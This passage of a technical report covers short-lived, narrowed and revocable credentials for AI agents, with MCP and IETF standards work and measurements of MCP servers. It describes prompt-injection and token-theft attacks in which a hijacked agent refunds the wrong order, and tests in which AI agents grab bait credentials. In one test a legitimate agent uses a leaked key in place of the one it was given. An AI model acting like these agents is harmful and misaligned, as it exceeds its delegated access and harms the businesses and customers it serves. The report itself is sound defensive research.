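Gallo's own answer is to check how each request follows from the one that started the task. The first step has a set of permissions, each a pair of an operation and a resource. Every later step must be a genuine continuation of the step before and may have the same permissions or fewer, but never more. For the refund, the sets might be:

```
C0 = {(read, order-1187), (refund, order-1187)}   customer's request
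C1 = {(read, order-1187), (refund, order-1187)}   support agent
C2 = {(refund, order-1187)}                       refund sub-agent
```

Since C2 is a subset of C1 and C1 is a subset of C0, no step can add permission to refund order 2291. Gallo also limits which programs may continue the chain. The shop could require every step to run in its own cluster, and later steps could tighten that rule but not relax it.

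Macaroons and other narrowing tokens already shrink permissions along a chain, as Gallo acknowledges. Gallo adds a rule that an agent may not bring in permissions it has from elsewhere. Suppose the refund sub-agent also holds a broad `refunds:write` token for another job. A narrow token for order 1187 doesn't stop it from using the broad one by mistake, which is the confused deputy problem. Under Gallo's rule, the broad token can't authorize calls in this chain, so the $900 refund fails.

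In one construction Gallo describes, a trusted component at each handoff observes which program receives the task, checks that its permissions haven't grown and signs a record linked to the previous one. The programs don't need keys, but the components do, so engineers still have to decide where to keep those keys. An attacker who controls a component can sign a false record. These checks also fail to protect pay.example if the sub-agent can bypass the components and present its broad token directly.

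Even an unbroken chain can end in a harmful request, such as one that refunds the right order to the attacker's bank account. Every step is valid because the operation and the order are both in C0.

The result also depends on who chooses C0, a question Gallo leaves out of scope. If a model works out the permissions from a free-text request after reading the tracking page, it may include order 2291 in C0, and the chain will then preserve the attacker's choice.

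## Matching a credential's lifetime to the time the action takes

A hijacked agent, or a thief who has both a token and its key, can misuse a permission only until it expires. A shorter lifetime therefore limits the damage even when every other check has passed.

A single refund depends on several lifetimes. The longest is usually that of the user's grant, the permission a person or company gave the agent. The client often holds this grant as a refresh token. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a refresh token expires after 90 days without use and otherwise lasts until someone revokes it, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*. Entra's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Hartman's example for the credential broker is a 60-second token, and the agent makes a new key pair for each token.

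| Credential | Typical lifetime | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| User's grant | Until 90 days pass without use (Microsoft) | The client has to ask the user again |
| Opaque handle | No standard value; about a minute in the earlier refund example | The broker refuses it |
| Access token | 60 to 90 minutes (Microsoft) or 60 seconds (Hartman) | The tool server refuses it |
| DPoP proof | Seconds or minutes | The runtime signs another |
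| DPoP key | No expiry in the standard; one token's lifetime in Hartman's design | The runtime makes a new key pair |
| Certificate | One hour by default in SPIRE | The runtime needs a new one to open a connection |

An agent that holds several credentials has to renew one as soon as the shortest-lived expires. A thief who steals them can often use the longest-lived one to renew the others, so a five-minute access token protects little if the 90-day refresh token is in the same file.

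A credential made from another one should also expire no later than its source. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a rule for delegation, so a main agent can't give a sub-agent more time than it has itself. Amazon's file storage service, S3, applies a similar rule to presigned URLs, links that let anyone who has them download or upload a file. If a program creates the link with a temporary credential, the link stops working when that credential expires, even if the link was set to expire later (AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*).

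### How many tokens are alive

If an action needs a token for d seconds and the token lives for T seconds, the excess exposure is T − d. If the issuer creates r tokens a second, the average number alive at any moment is r × T. For a shop whose agents make 10,000 calls a day, each with its own token:

```
r = 10,000 / 86,400 = 0.116 tokens per second
```

| Lifetime, T | Excess if the call needs the token for 1 second | Tokens alive on average |
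|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59 minutes 59 seconds | 417 |
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes 59 seconds | 35 |
| 1 minute | 59 seconds | 7 |
| 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.6 |

A thief who copies the shop's logs may get a year's worth of tokens, but only those that haven't expired will work. If tokens last one hour, about 417 will work on average. If they last five seconds and calls arrive at random, the thief will find no working token more than half the time. If the shop makes all its calls in an eight-hour day, the average number of working tokens during those hours is three times as high.

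The risk depends on what each token permits as well as how many are valid at once. An agent that reuses one broad token all afternoon has only one valid token, but that token can refund any order in the shop.

The average falls further if the issuer or the server cancels each token as soon as the agent has used it. With one-second calls, it falls to 0.12, whatever the value of T. But some agents crash before they make the call, and some cancellations fail. If 1% of one-hour tokens are never cancelled, the average rises to 4.3, nearly all of it from those uncancelled tokens. With one-minute tokens and the same failure rate, it is only 0.2, so a short expiry time is still useful as a backstop.

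GitHub offers this kind of early cancellation. Its build service creates a token for each job, and the token expires when the job finishes, according to GitHub's documentation for a server version it discontinued in April 2026. A separate GitHub tool revokes its own token at the end of a job. A user, mithunpandey (2023), reported in *Do not attempt to revoke token if it already expired* that this step failed whenever the job had taken more than an hour, because the token had already expired and GitHub rejected the revocation request. The developers fixed this. Similar code should treat "already expired" as success.

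It's less obvious when a conversation has ended. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran agents on Amazon's agent-hosting service and found that a customer-service conversation took 33 seconds on average. The service kept the session's environment for another 15 minutes unless the client closed the session. A token tied to the session's lifetime would last 28 times as long as the conversation.

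### Arrival and completion

Many servers check the expiry time only when a request arrives. If a client starts a large download from S3 just before its link expires, the download continues past the expiry time. If the connection then drops, a new request with the same link fails. A 30-second credential can therefore be enough for a two-hour transfer, as long as the agent can get another credential if the connection drops.

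Some services set separate time limits for starting a session and continuing it. Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes tokens for live conversations with its Gemini models. By default, a client has one minute to open a session and 30 minutes to send messages over it. The developer can also limit a token to one session, so someone who steals it after the client has connected can't open another.

For most tool calls, then, d runs from the moment of issue to the server's last check of the token, which may be long before the work is finished. The lifetime has to cover the delay before the request arrives and any difference between the two clocks:

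```
T = delay from issue to arrival + clock error
```

A credential's lifetime depends heavily on how many of the slowest calls it must cover. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call took 0.3 seconds, but one in ten took more than 13.6 seconds and one in a hundred took more than 3.6 minutes. A token would need a lifetime of about four minutes to outlast 99% of these calls.

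For 253,391 of the Codex calls, the researchers could separate the tool's running time from overhead such as approval, start-up and returning the output. This overhead was 0.13 seconds at the median and ten seconds at the 99th percentile. Most of these calls were commands on the developer's own machine, so the numbers are only a rough guide to delays in reaching a web API. Still, most of the four minutes seems to pass after the server has accepted the request.

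The shop should measure its own delays by comparing each token's issue time with the time its request reaches pay.example. If 99.9% of requests arrive within ten seconds and the clocks differ by at most five seconds, a 15-second lifetime is long enough. About ten of the 10,000 daily calls would arrive late, and the runtime could get a new token for each. If each failure meant asking a manager again, the shop might accept a longer lifetime.

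Clock errors matter more as token lifetimes get shorter, just as they do with DPoP proofs. Servers and issuers often allow for these errors, which also gives thieves more time to use a stolen token. Microsoft adds five minutes to the configured lifetime of its tokens in SAML, an older format for signing in to business software. With the same allowance, a five-second token would work for 305 seconds, and the shop would have an average of 35 valid tokens at a time instead of 0.6.

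### Queues, approvals and long jobs

A token can expire while the call it was issued for is waiting to run. In a forum thread on GitHub's build service, *##[error]Bad credentials*, a user quotes a warning from the documentation that a token may expire before its job starts if the job has been queued for more than an hour. The simplest remedy is to queue only a description of the job and issue the token when the job leaves the queue.

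The same applies to approvals. Hartman's broker gives a manager five minutes to respond, so a 60-second token issued with the request could expire before the manager has read it. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median wait for a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes. Approval times may differ from these pauses between messages, but a token that allowed for such waits would have to last far longer than the refund itself takes.

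Hartman's broker creates the token only after approval, so the wait for approval uses none of the token's lifetime and leaves no token to steal. The runtime should likewise request a token after the model has chosen a tool, because the agents in Sreenivasa's tests waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model reply. The approval needs its own expiry time, or an agent could use Monday's approval on Friday, after the customer has already been refunded another way.

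A retry can fail if the first attempt used up most of the token's lifetime. The runtime can request a new token for the retry and send the same refund identifier.

Jobs that call a service repeatedly for hours need more than one token. In Jenkins' *GitHub app token expires after 1 hours*, a user of Jenkins, which builds and tests software, describes a scan of GitHub repositories that outlasted its one-hour token. When the token expired, Jenkins continued anonymously, which limited it to 60 requests an hour, and the scan couldn't finish. Stopping with a clear error would have been better, because users can't tell from a slow job that the credential is the cause.

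Short lifetimes can also push people back to permanent keys. GitHub's build token lasts at most six hours on GitHub's machines, and GitHub can renew it for up to 24 hours on a customer's machines. For longer jobs, GitHub's documentation suggests a personal access token or another method. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* has a better answer to a similar problem. AWS limits the credentials to an hour if Spacelift obtains them through a role of its own, but they can last up to 12 hours if the machine that does the work obtains them directly. Twelve hours is still a long time to keep a credential in memory, and a job that can get a new one for each step doesn't need one that lasts that long.

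### Refresh, fresh issue and leases

The July 2026 version of MCP explains how clients can request a refresh token. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects this with agents that work across several systems for long periods. The authorization server can stop the next refresh if the user withdraws the grant. But it usually has no information about what the agent will do next, so a hijacked agent can refresh as easily as one that hasn't been hijacked.

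Alternatively, the agent can prove its identity and request a new token for each step. Google Cloud's service-account tokens work roughly this way. They come without a refresh token, so a program has to repeat the original request when its token expires (Google Cloud, *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts*). A broker that receives these requests can compare each step with the task. A six-hour job with 200 calls would need 200 tokens, but none would have to last much longer than its call.

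A lease is the issuer's record of a credential it has issued and when that credential expires. Hartman's broker never renews a lease, but it can end one early if something looks wrong. Not renewing leases suits tasks with a clear end, because access stops even if nobody remembers to revoke it. For longer tasks, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends a series of short grants, each recorded in the audit log. The series needs an overall limit, such as two hours for one complaint, or an agent could keep requesting new grants indefinitely.

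Requesting a new token for each refund is probably worth the extra call to the issuer. If a service offers only refresh tokens, the broker can keep the refresh token and give the agent a shorter-lived credential.

### When the platform's minimum is too long

Many platforms won't issue a 15-second token. Okta's minimum is five minutes, including for AI agents, although it plans to lower the limit for them. Microsoft's minimum is ten minutes. On AWS, a program that takes on a role gets credentials for at least 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, and the default is one hour, according to AWS's *maxSessionDuration*. Tokens for a GitHub App always last an hour, according to GitHub's instructions for creating them.

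Other platforms allow much shorter lifetimes but don't use them by default. Auth0, an identity service that Okta owns, accepts a lifetime of one second (Auth0's *Minimum Lifetime of an Access Token*). Its default is 24 hours and its maximum is 30 days (Auth0's *Update Access Token Lifetime*). Google Cloud lets the caller choose a service-account token's lifetime in seconds, and its *Method* page for these tokens gives no minimum.

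| Platform | Minimum | Default | Tokens alive at the minimum, for 10,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | 1 second | 24 hours | 0.1 |
| Google Cloud service accounts | None given | 1 hour | |
| Okta | 5 minutes | Set by the customer's policy | 35 |
| Microsoft Entra | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes | 69 |
| AWS roles | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 104 |
| GitHub Apps | 1 hour | 1 hour | 417 |

If a refund takes one second and the token lasts 15 minutes, the best solution is to keep the token in the broker and give the agent a handle that expires in seconds.

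If the agent has to hold the token, most of the protection has to come from the token's permissions and its binding to a key. A tool server can also set its own age limit. The refund token contains its issue time, `iat`, so pay.example could refuse any token more than 15 seconds old, even if its `exp` is an hour away. pay.example's developers would have to agree to add this check, and the server would then refuse most calls from an agent that reuses its tokens.

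Okta suggests combining five-minute tokens with checks in a hook, which is custom code that runs when Okta issues a token. The hook can't set a lifetime below five minutes. Okta also warns that changing the token lifetime affects every client of the same authorization server, so an organization may want a separate server for its agents.

### Revocation depends on the message arriving

Microsoft also offers the opposite approach, a long-lived token that it can revoke. If the client and the service both support this, an Entra access token may last 24 to 28 hours, and Microsoft revokes it in near real time when, for example, an administrator disables the account. The client requests tokens less often, and a revoked user may lose access sooner than with a one-hour token that can't be revoked.

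It is difficult to tell every server that a token has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens as a compromise between checking tokens offline and asking another service about each one. The issuer refuses to renew a revoked token, so the agent loses access within five minutes.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation message gets lost near the end of its journey. They divided revocation into six stages:

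- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sender puts a signed message in its queue.
- C2: a receiver acknowledges the message.
- C3: the receiver checks and stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the permission and confirms this.
- C5: none of the gateways lets a forbidden change through during a set period.

In the main experiment, calls to a file store and a database passed through eight gateways, each of which kept a record of which permissions were valid. Two receivers forwarded revocations to four gateways each. The researchers blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so delivery appeared successful from the sender's side.

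They then sent 225 calls that the gateways should have refused. The four isolated gateways accepted all 112 calls they received, and each one changed a file or a database row. The other four gateways refused the remaining 113. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines. When the link was working, the gateways accepted none of these calls.

The researchers fixed the figure of 112 in advance by assigning those calls to the isolated gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. The test does show that a "delivered" status can be accurate while half the gateways still accept a revoked permission. Liu and colleagues also tried an existing test agent that chose its next step after each reply. In 20 runs with a complete revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the blocked link, it made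 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes.

If those permissions had lasted 60 seconds and the gateways had checked the time, the isolated gateways would have stopped accepting them within a minute, even with the link down, because expiry doesn't depend on receiving a message.

Liu and colleagues' results are less favourable to expiry. They simulated ten methods on 1,000 gateways, with revocations failing to reach 20% of the gateways by the normal route. A 60-second expiry failed their test because it produced no confirmation that a revocation had taken effect. That confirmation matters to an auditor, but it is separate from how long a thief keeps access. The most effective method sent messages directly, let gateways repair each other's gaps and kept a readable log. It let through 0.9 revoked calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log. When half the gateways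 missed the direct message, it let through only 1.7, but it used more messages than the researchers' limit allowed.

Work that a service has already accepted may continue after the credential expires or is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the process exit. A remote worker can still act on a message from the task that a queue elsewhere had already accepted. Similarly, if pay.example accepts refunds all day and pays them at midnight, a token's expiry at 10:05 does not stop the payment of a refund accepted before then.

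Zhu and Wang's remedy is a fence, a check at the point where the service makes the change final. In a small set of simulated runs, a scheduled change still went through after the task was cancelled or its permission withdrawn, but adding a fence stopped it. Each service has to build its own fence, and a fence can't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

If a token can be used only once, the server rejects any copy presented after that use, even if the token hasn't expired. The server has to keep each used identifier only until its token expires, so with 10,000 one-hour tokens a day it would hold about 417 at a time. But if a thief presents the token first, the thief's request succeeds and the agent's fails. That unexpected refusal gives the shop something to investigate, which a reusable token wouldn't. Single-use tokens still need an expiry time, because an unused one would otherwise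 stay valid indefinitely.

### Load on the issuer, and outages

An agent that makes 300 calls in a four-hour afternoon needs four one-hour tokens, or 300 if it gets one per call. Microsoft warns that shorter lifetimes reduce performance because tokens must be replaced more often. At one token per call, the shop's 10,000 calls a day would require a new token about every nine seconds, which is a very light load. A service with 100 million calls a day would need 1,157 tokens a second. If each took ten milliseconds to issue, Hartman's upper limit for an automatic approval, the issuer would be handling about 12 requests at any moment. A few machines could reasonably handle that, although looking up policies or calling a slow vault would add to the load.

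Bursts of token requests are harder to handle than the average load. If a thousand agents start at nine o'clock with one-hour tokens, they will all need new ones at ten. Microsoft gives each Entra token a random lifetime partly to avoid such hourly spikes, according to its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

Outages are the stronger objection to short lifetimes. If the issuer fails for ten minutes, about one in six agents holding one-hour tokens of mixed ages will need a new token before service returns, while every agent holding a one-minute token will need one. The shop's engineers may then be tempted to let pay.example accept expired tokens until the issuer recovers. If it accepted any token from the past day, all 10,000 of that day's tokens would work again, including any in logs a thief had copied.

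Hartman's rule that the broker must refuse requests during such a failure is less disruptive if the shop runs the issuer in more than one place and gives low-risk reads longer-lived tokens than payments. Most refunds can also wait ten minutes in a queue. An agent that controls a factory valve may not be able to wait, so it is better to give it longer-lived tokens for a few safe actions.

### Attackers that need only seconds

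Short lifetimes work best against someone who finds a token later, in a log or a backup. They help much less against software that uses a token as soon as it gets one. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents attacked a gateway that offered them a fake credential as bait. Three of them took it and first used it 39, 54 and 59 seconds later. A real token issued when they received it and valid for one minute would still have been valid in all three cases.

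Those times are probably longer than an attacker would need. The models ran on the operator's own machine, and in another round six agents sharing one model service completed only about five turns each in three minutes. A malicious library doesn't need to wait for a model. It can copy a token and send its own request in well under a second, before even a five-second token expires.

The gateway in this test revoked an agent's access the first time the agent used the bait, and then refused 58 further requests from the three attackers. Automatic revocation is fast enough to limit a machine-speed attack after its first call, but it can also block legitimate agents. In another round, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used the "leaked" one it had come across, and the gateway revoked its access.

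## What tests and deployed agent systems show

The earlier tests each covered one part of the design, such as hiding a key or delivering a revocation. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) combined narrow permissions, short lifetimes and binding to a workload identity in one small broker, then attacked it. They also examined what four widely used agent frameworks do without a broker. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells software that controls what agents may do.

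They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and they count a system as well governed only if the agent still can't exceed its delegated permissions. They also assume that the broker works correctly and that workload identities are genuine.

### Four attacks on four frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi tested four attacks. The table describes each one using the shop example and gives the main credential property they list against it.

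| Attack | Example in the shop | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | A hidden instruction makes the support agent refund order 2291 | Narrower permissions |
| Token theft and replay | A thief uses the agent's token from another computer | Binding to a workload identity, short lifetime |
| Privilege escalation | A hijacked agent asks for wider permissions or calls a tool outside its task | Permissions that can only shrink, short lifetime |
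| Compromised sub-agent | An attacker controls a sub-agent that received the main agent's full token | Narrower permissions at each hand-off |

Binding a token to a key or identity is the main defence against only one of the four. All four defences also rely on software outside the model to make the decision.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a "default runtime". It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes that token unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and lets the model decide whether an action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as anyone would expect from that description. It matters more whether real frameworks work the same way, and here the researchers used three methods:

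- They ran LangGraph 1.2.10. They replaced the model with a script that requested forbidden tool calls, then observed whether the framework carried them out.
- They read the code that runs tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, without carrying out the attacks.
- They read MCP's authorization specification of 28 July 2026.

With default settings, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of the attacks. They also met none of Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements, which include short-lived credentials, revocation and a tamper-evident log. Developers can add their own checks, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. These results therefore apply to the default settings and are weak evidence of how many working agents are exposed.

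MCP did slightly better. It partly prevents token replay, because a token meant for one server should fail at every other, but a thief can still replay it at the intended server. The paper's two tables disagree on the other criteria. One gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit, while the other does the reverse. The paper also credits MCP with short-lived tokens by default, although MCP only recommends them.

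Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* by Mellafe Zuvic (2026). It addressed the narrower question of whether a framework checks a tool call's arguments, such as order 2291 and $900, before running it, or only checks whether the agent may use the refund tool. The audit covered LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks each call's arguments and refuses calls it can't approve. The two studies used different methods and reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, the only framework both covered. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen therefore still rest on one team's reading of the code.

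### Inside the prototype broker

The broker is about 160 lines of Python. When the main agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a new token with fewer permissions and a short lifetime, bound to the sub-agent's workload identity. Only the workload named in a token may delegate it further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, who is presenting it and what it permits.

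The broker blocked all four attacks. Dantuluri and Sundi then tried 11 attacks on the broker itself:

- They forged a token from scratch, and again with a guessed secret.
- They removed a restriction, loosened one, and supplied a malformed one.
- They replayed a stolen token, and tried to bind one to a different identity.
- They asked for wider permissions during an exchange, and tried to delegate a token they didn't hold.
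- They used an expired token, and a token derived from a revoked one.

All 11 failed, and the broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second result is almost no evidence of the signature's strength. The broker signs tokens with HMAC, and if the tags are 256 bits long, the chance that any of 200,000 random guesses would pass is below one in 10⁷¹. The test could only have exposed a programming mistake, which is still worth looking for in new code.

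One test used 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker enforced the limits it was given, but the size of the reduction reflects the test's setup, because 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the scenarios gave to sub-agents.

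The comparison also changes several things at once. An ordinary bearer token limited to the same 1.5 actions would have produced the same figure, because a compromised sub-agent can use its own token whether or not the token is bound. This experiment supports narrow permissions but provides no evidence about binding. Dantuluri and Sundi put less weight on the ratio than on the fact that the damage doesn't grow with the environment. If the shop adds ten more services, a sub-agent with permission to refund order 1187 still can't do anything else.

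Each authorization took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each token exchange about 5.4. A broker on another machine would add a network trip, and checking a DPoP proof would add a public-key signature, which takes longer than an HMAC. Hartman allows up to 10 milliseconds for an automatic approval, nearly 4,000 times the measured authorization time. Even 10 milliseconds is short compared with the 2.7 seconds that Sreenivasa's agents typically waited for a model to reply, so the paper's conclusion that speed isn't the obstacle is probably right.

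### The attack that worked

In another test, the attacker presented both a stolen token and the victim's workload identity, and the broker accepted them. Dantuluri and Sundi report that the design assumes workload identities are genuine. That assumption is reasonable if a thief finds a token in a log, but much less so if a poisoned library is running inside the support agent's runtime, because that process would still pass SPIRE's checks.

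In these tests, the researchers supplied the narrow permissions. *PAuth*, another 2026 paper that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, tries to derive permissions from the user's request, so that a server can check that an order number came from the request and not from injected text.

Nobody outside VotalAI can repeat the tests because the company hasn't released the code. The researchers also haven't connected the broker to any of the four frameworks or tried it with a live model. The results don't apply to VotalAI's commercial product, which is built differently and relies on customers' existing identity providers, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, to bind tokens. Its protection against replay therefore depends on how each customer has configured those providers.

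Separately from its prototype, the paper compares nine standards and token formats with the eight requirements, and none meets them all. DPoP and mutual TLS each meet one. Macaroons and Biscuit are good at narrowing permissions, while SPIFFE is good at identity, short lifetimes and key rotation. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to issue a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-off, bind it to the receiving agent, and enforce its limits with software outside the model.

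### What MCP requires

Without such a recipe, much depends on MCP because so many tool servers follow it. The rules below come from the July revision and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*.

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Support authorization at all | Optional |
| The client names the target server when it requests a token | Required |
| The server rejects tokens meant for other servers | Required |
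| The server doesn't pass the client's token on to another API | Required |
| The authorization server replaces refresh tokens regularly, for clients that can't keep a secret | Required |
| The authorization server issues short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| The client proves possession of a key, through DPoP or mutual TLS | Not mentioned |

The required rules apply only to systems that support authorization. MCP also exempts servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the client directly. Those servers should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a permanent API key in an environment variable.

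The ban on token passthrough addresses a common shortcut. If an MCP server at tools.example forwarded the agent's token to pay.example and pay.example accepted it, anyone who stole the token from either server could use it at both.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires a client to name the target server when requesting a token, even if the authorization server ignores that field. The token is restricted to that server only if the authorization server supports the restriction. The specification also gives no maximum lifetime for "short-lived" tokens, so a company that keeps Auth0's 24-hour default could argue that it complies.

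When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, Model Context Protocol also advises the client to request the missing scope together with all those it requested before. This makes tokens broader over time. A support agent might start with `orders:read`, add `refunds:write` for its first refund and add `addresses:write` when a customer moves house. By evening, one token permits all three. This saves the customer from approving the same access repeatedly, but a token stolen late in the day gives the thief far more access than one stolen in the morning.

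The July revision did tighten authorization in other ways. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) describes six changes, the most important of which address a risk that MCP makes more common. An MCP client may work with a dozen authorization servers at once, and a malicious server can try to trick the client into handing over a code or token that another server issued. Clients must now check which server a response came from, if the response includes that information, and keep a separate registration for each server.

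None of the six changes adds proof of possession. Tigera, which sells security software for agents, also points out that the token identifies the application hosting the agents, so two hundred agents in one application look like one client. DPoP alone wouldn't change this, because a server still couldn't tell which agent had made a request if all two hundred signed with the application's key.

### The proposal to add DPoP to MCP

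A proposal to add DPoP (SEP-1932) was in review in March 2026, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post. The maintainers were willing to review such work as time allowed but had not made it a priority.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 22 August, lists finishing the DPoP specification and getting it widely adopted among its goals for the following six to twelve months. According to the roadmap, MCP authorization assumes that a person with a browser is present, but more and more callers are agents working for someone who isn't there, so existing servers depend on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The roadmap assigns the work to a group that was still forming and states that its goals aren't firm commitments.

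The proposal, SEP-1932, had not been accepted by 26 November, according to Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals. At the end of October, Model Context Protocol's draft of the next authorization rules still mentioned neither DPoP nor mutual TLS. Standards-track proposals also need conformance tests before becoming final, which may add to the wait. The roadmap has no comparable proposal for mutual TLS. The MCP authorization discussion group leaves mutual TLS to the group responsible for connections, according to Model Context Protocol.

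Developers who control both the client and the server can already use DPoP with MCP. The identity company Frontegg publishes a package that adds DPoP to MCP's standard client software, and the package's example connects to Frontegg's own gateway.

### The IETF's framework for agents

The IETF's agent framework, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues that the WIMSE group discussed in June, goes further than MCP on binding. Four engineers from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity published the first version on 2 March, according to IAMDevBox (2026), a website about identity software. Authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by July. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they stand to gain if agents need proper identities, but they would also have to build whatever the framework requires.

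The status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues shows that the working group had adopted it by 9 September under a new name, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for all the functions that give an agent an identity and control its permissions. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

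The July version, the last before adoption, has these rules for an agent's own credentials:

- They must be cryptographically bound to the agent's identifier.
- They must have an expiry time.
- They should be short-lived.
- They may use hardware to protect the private key.

Campbell and co-authors call static API keys an "antipattern" because they aren't bound to anything, don't identify the agent and are hard to replace. For proof of possession, they describe mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens and HTTP Message Signatures. DPoP doesn't appear in that chapter, although Campbell also co-wrote the DPoP standard.

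The draft by Kasselman and colleagues accepts a SPIFFE token that it describes as a short-lived bearer credential, which a thief could use until it expired. The draft's binding rule covers the credential that identifies the agent, but not the separate access token that the agent sends to a tool. For access tokens, the draft refers to OAuth's general security guidance and states a preference for tokens that are short-lived and limited to one audience, but it adds no requirement that they be bound to a key. A shop could therefore give its agent a hardware-protected identity, use that identity to get an ordinary bearer token for pay.example, and still follow the draft.

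In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rated an early version of the draft as only a partial answer, partly because its security sections were unfinished. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the standards the draft builds on.

MCP and the IETF may converge, since some of the same people work on both. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, wrote a draft that applies AIMS to platforms hosting many agents for each customer, and is also one of the two maintainers responsible for agent identity in MCP.

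### What tool servers use now

The best count of current practice comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers that replied by hand and found that one was not a real MCP server.

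| What the server asked for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40% figure probably overstates the risk. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers. The percentages are also based on network addresses, so one company can appear many times. Of 1,118 OAuth servers that the researchers examined more closely, 387 were duplicates.

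OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. These servers aren't typical, because the researchers could test only those that let new clients register automatically and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls.

Automatic registration was the most common problem, affecting 96.6% of the tested servers. In one version of the attack, the attacker registers a client with their website as the return address, then sends a victim a genuine approval link. If the victim approves, the authorization server sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. DPoP would not prevent this, as with the phone calls to Salesforce customers in 2025, because the attacker would hold the key to which the token is bound.

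Ganesan cites an analysis of open-source MCP servers in which only 8.5% used OAuth, a lower share than Zhou and colleagues found. Both counts can be right because they cover different sets of servers. Zhou and colleagues counted only servers reachable over the internet, while open-source projects include many that people run on their own computers, where MCP's guidance is to take credentials from the environment. Zhou and colleagues' figures deserve more weight because their paper explains how they found and checked the servers.

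Otsuka and colleagues, at the Singapore organisation AIFT, cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations reported running agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% reported treating agents as having their own identities. If agents share a key, an organisation can't revoke one misbehaving agent's access without revoking the others' too.

Keys written directly into published files seem to be rarer. Chen and colleagues found them in about 0.6% of the agent skills they sampled. This is a minimum, because they tested only the skills that their first search had flagged.

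None of these figures shows how many servers check DPoP or mutual TLS. Zhou and colleagues put every OAuth server in one category, whether or not it binds its tokens. Probably few servers do these checks, because MCP specifies bearer tokens and hasn't yet defined an alternative. Major APIs still usually use the bearer tokens that Posta describes, though Google Cloud's bound tokens are an exception.
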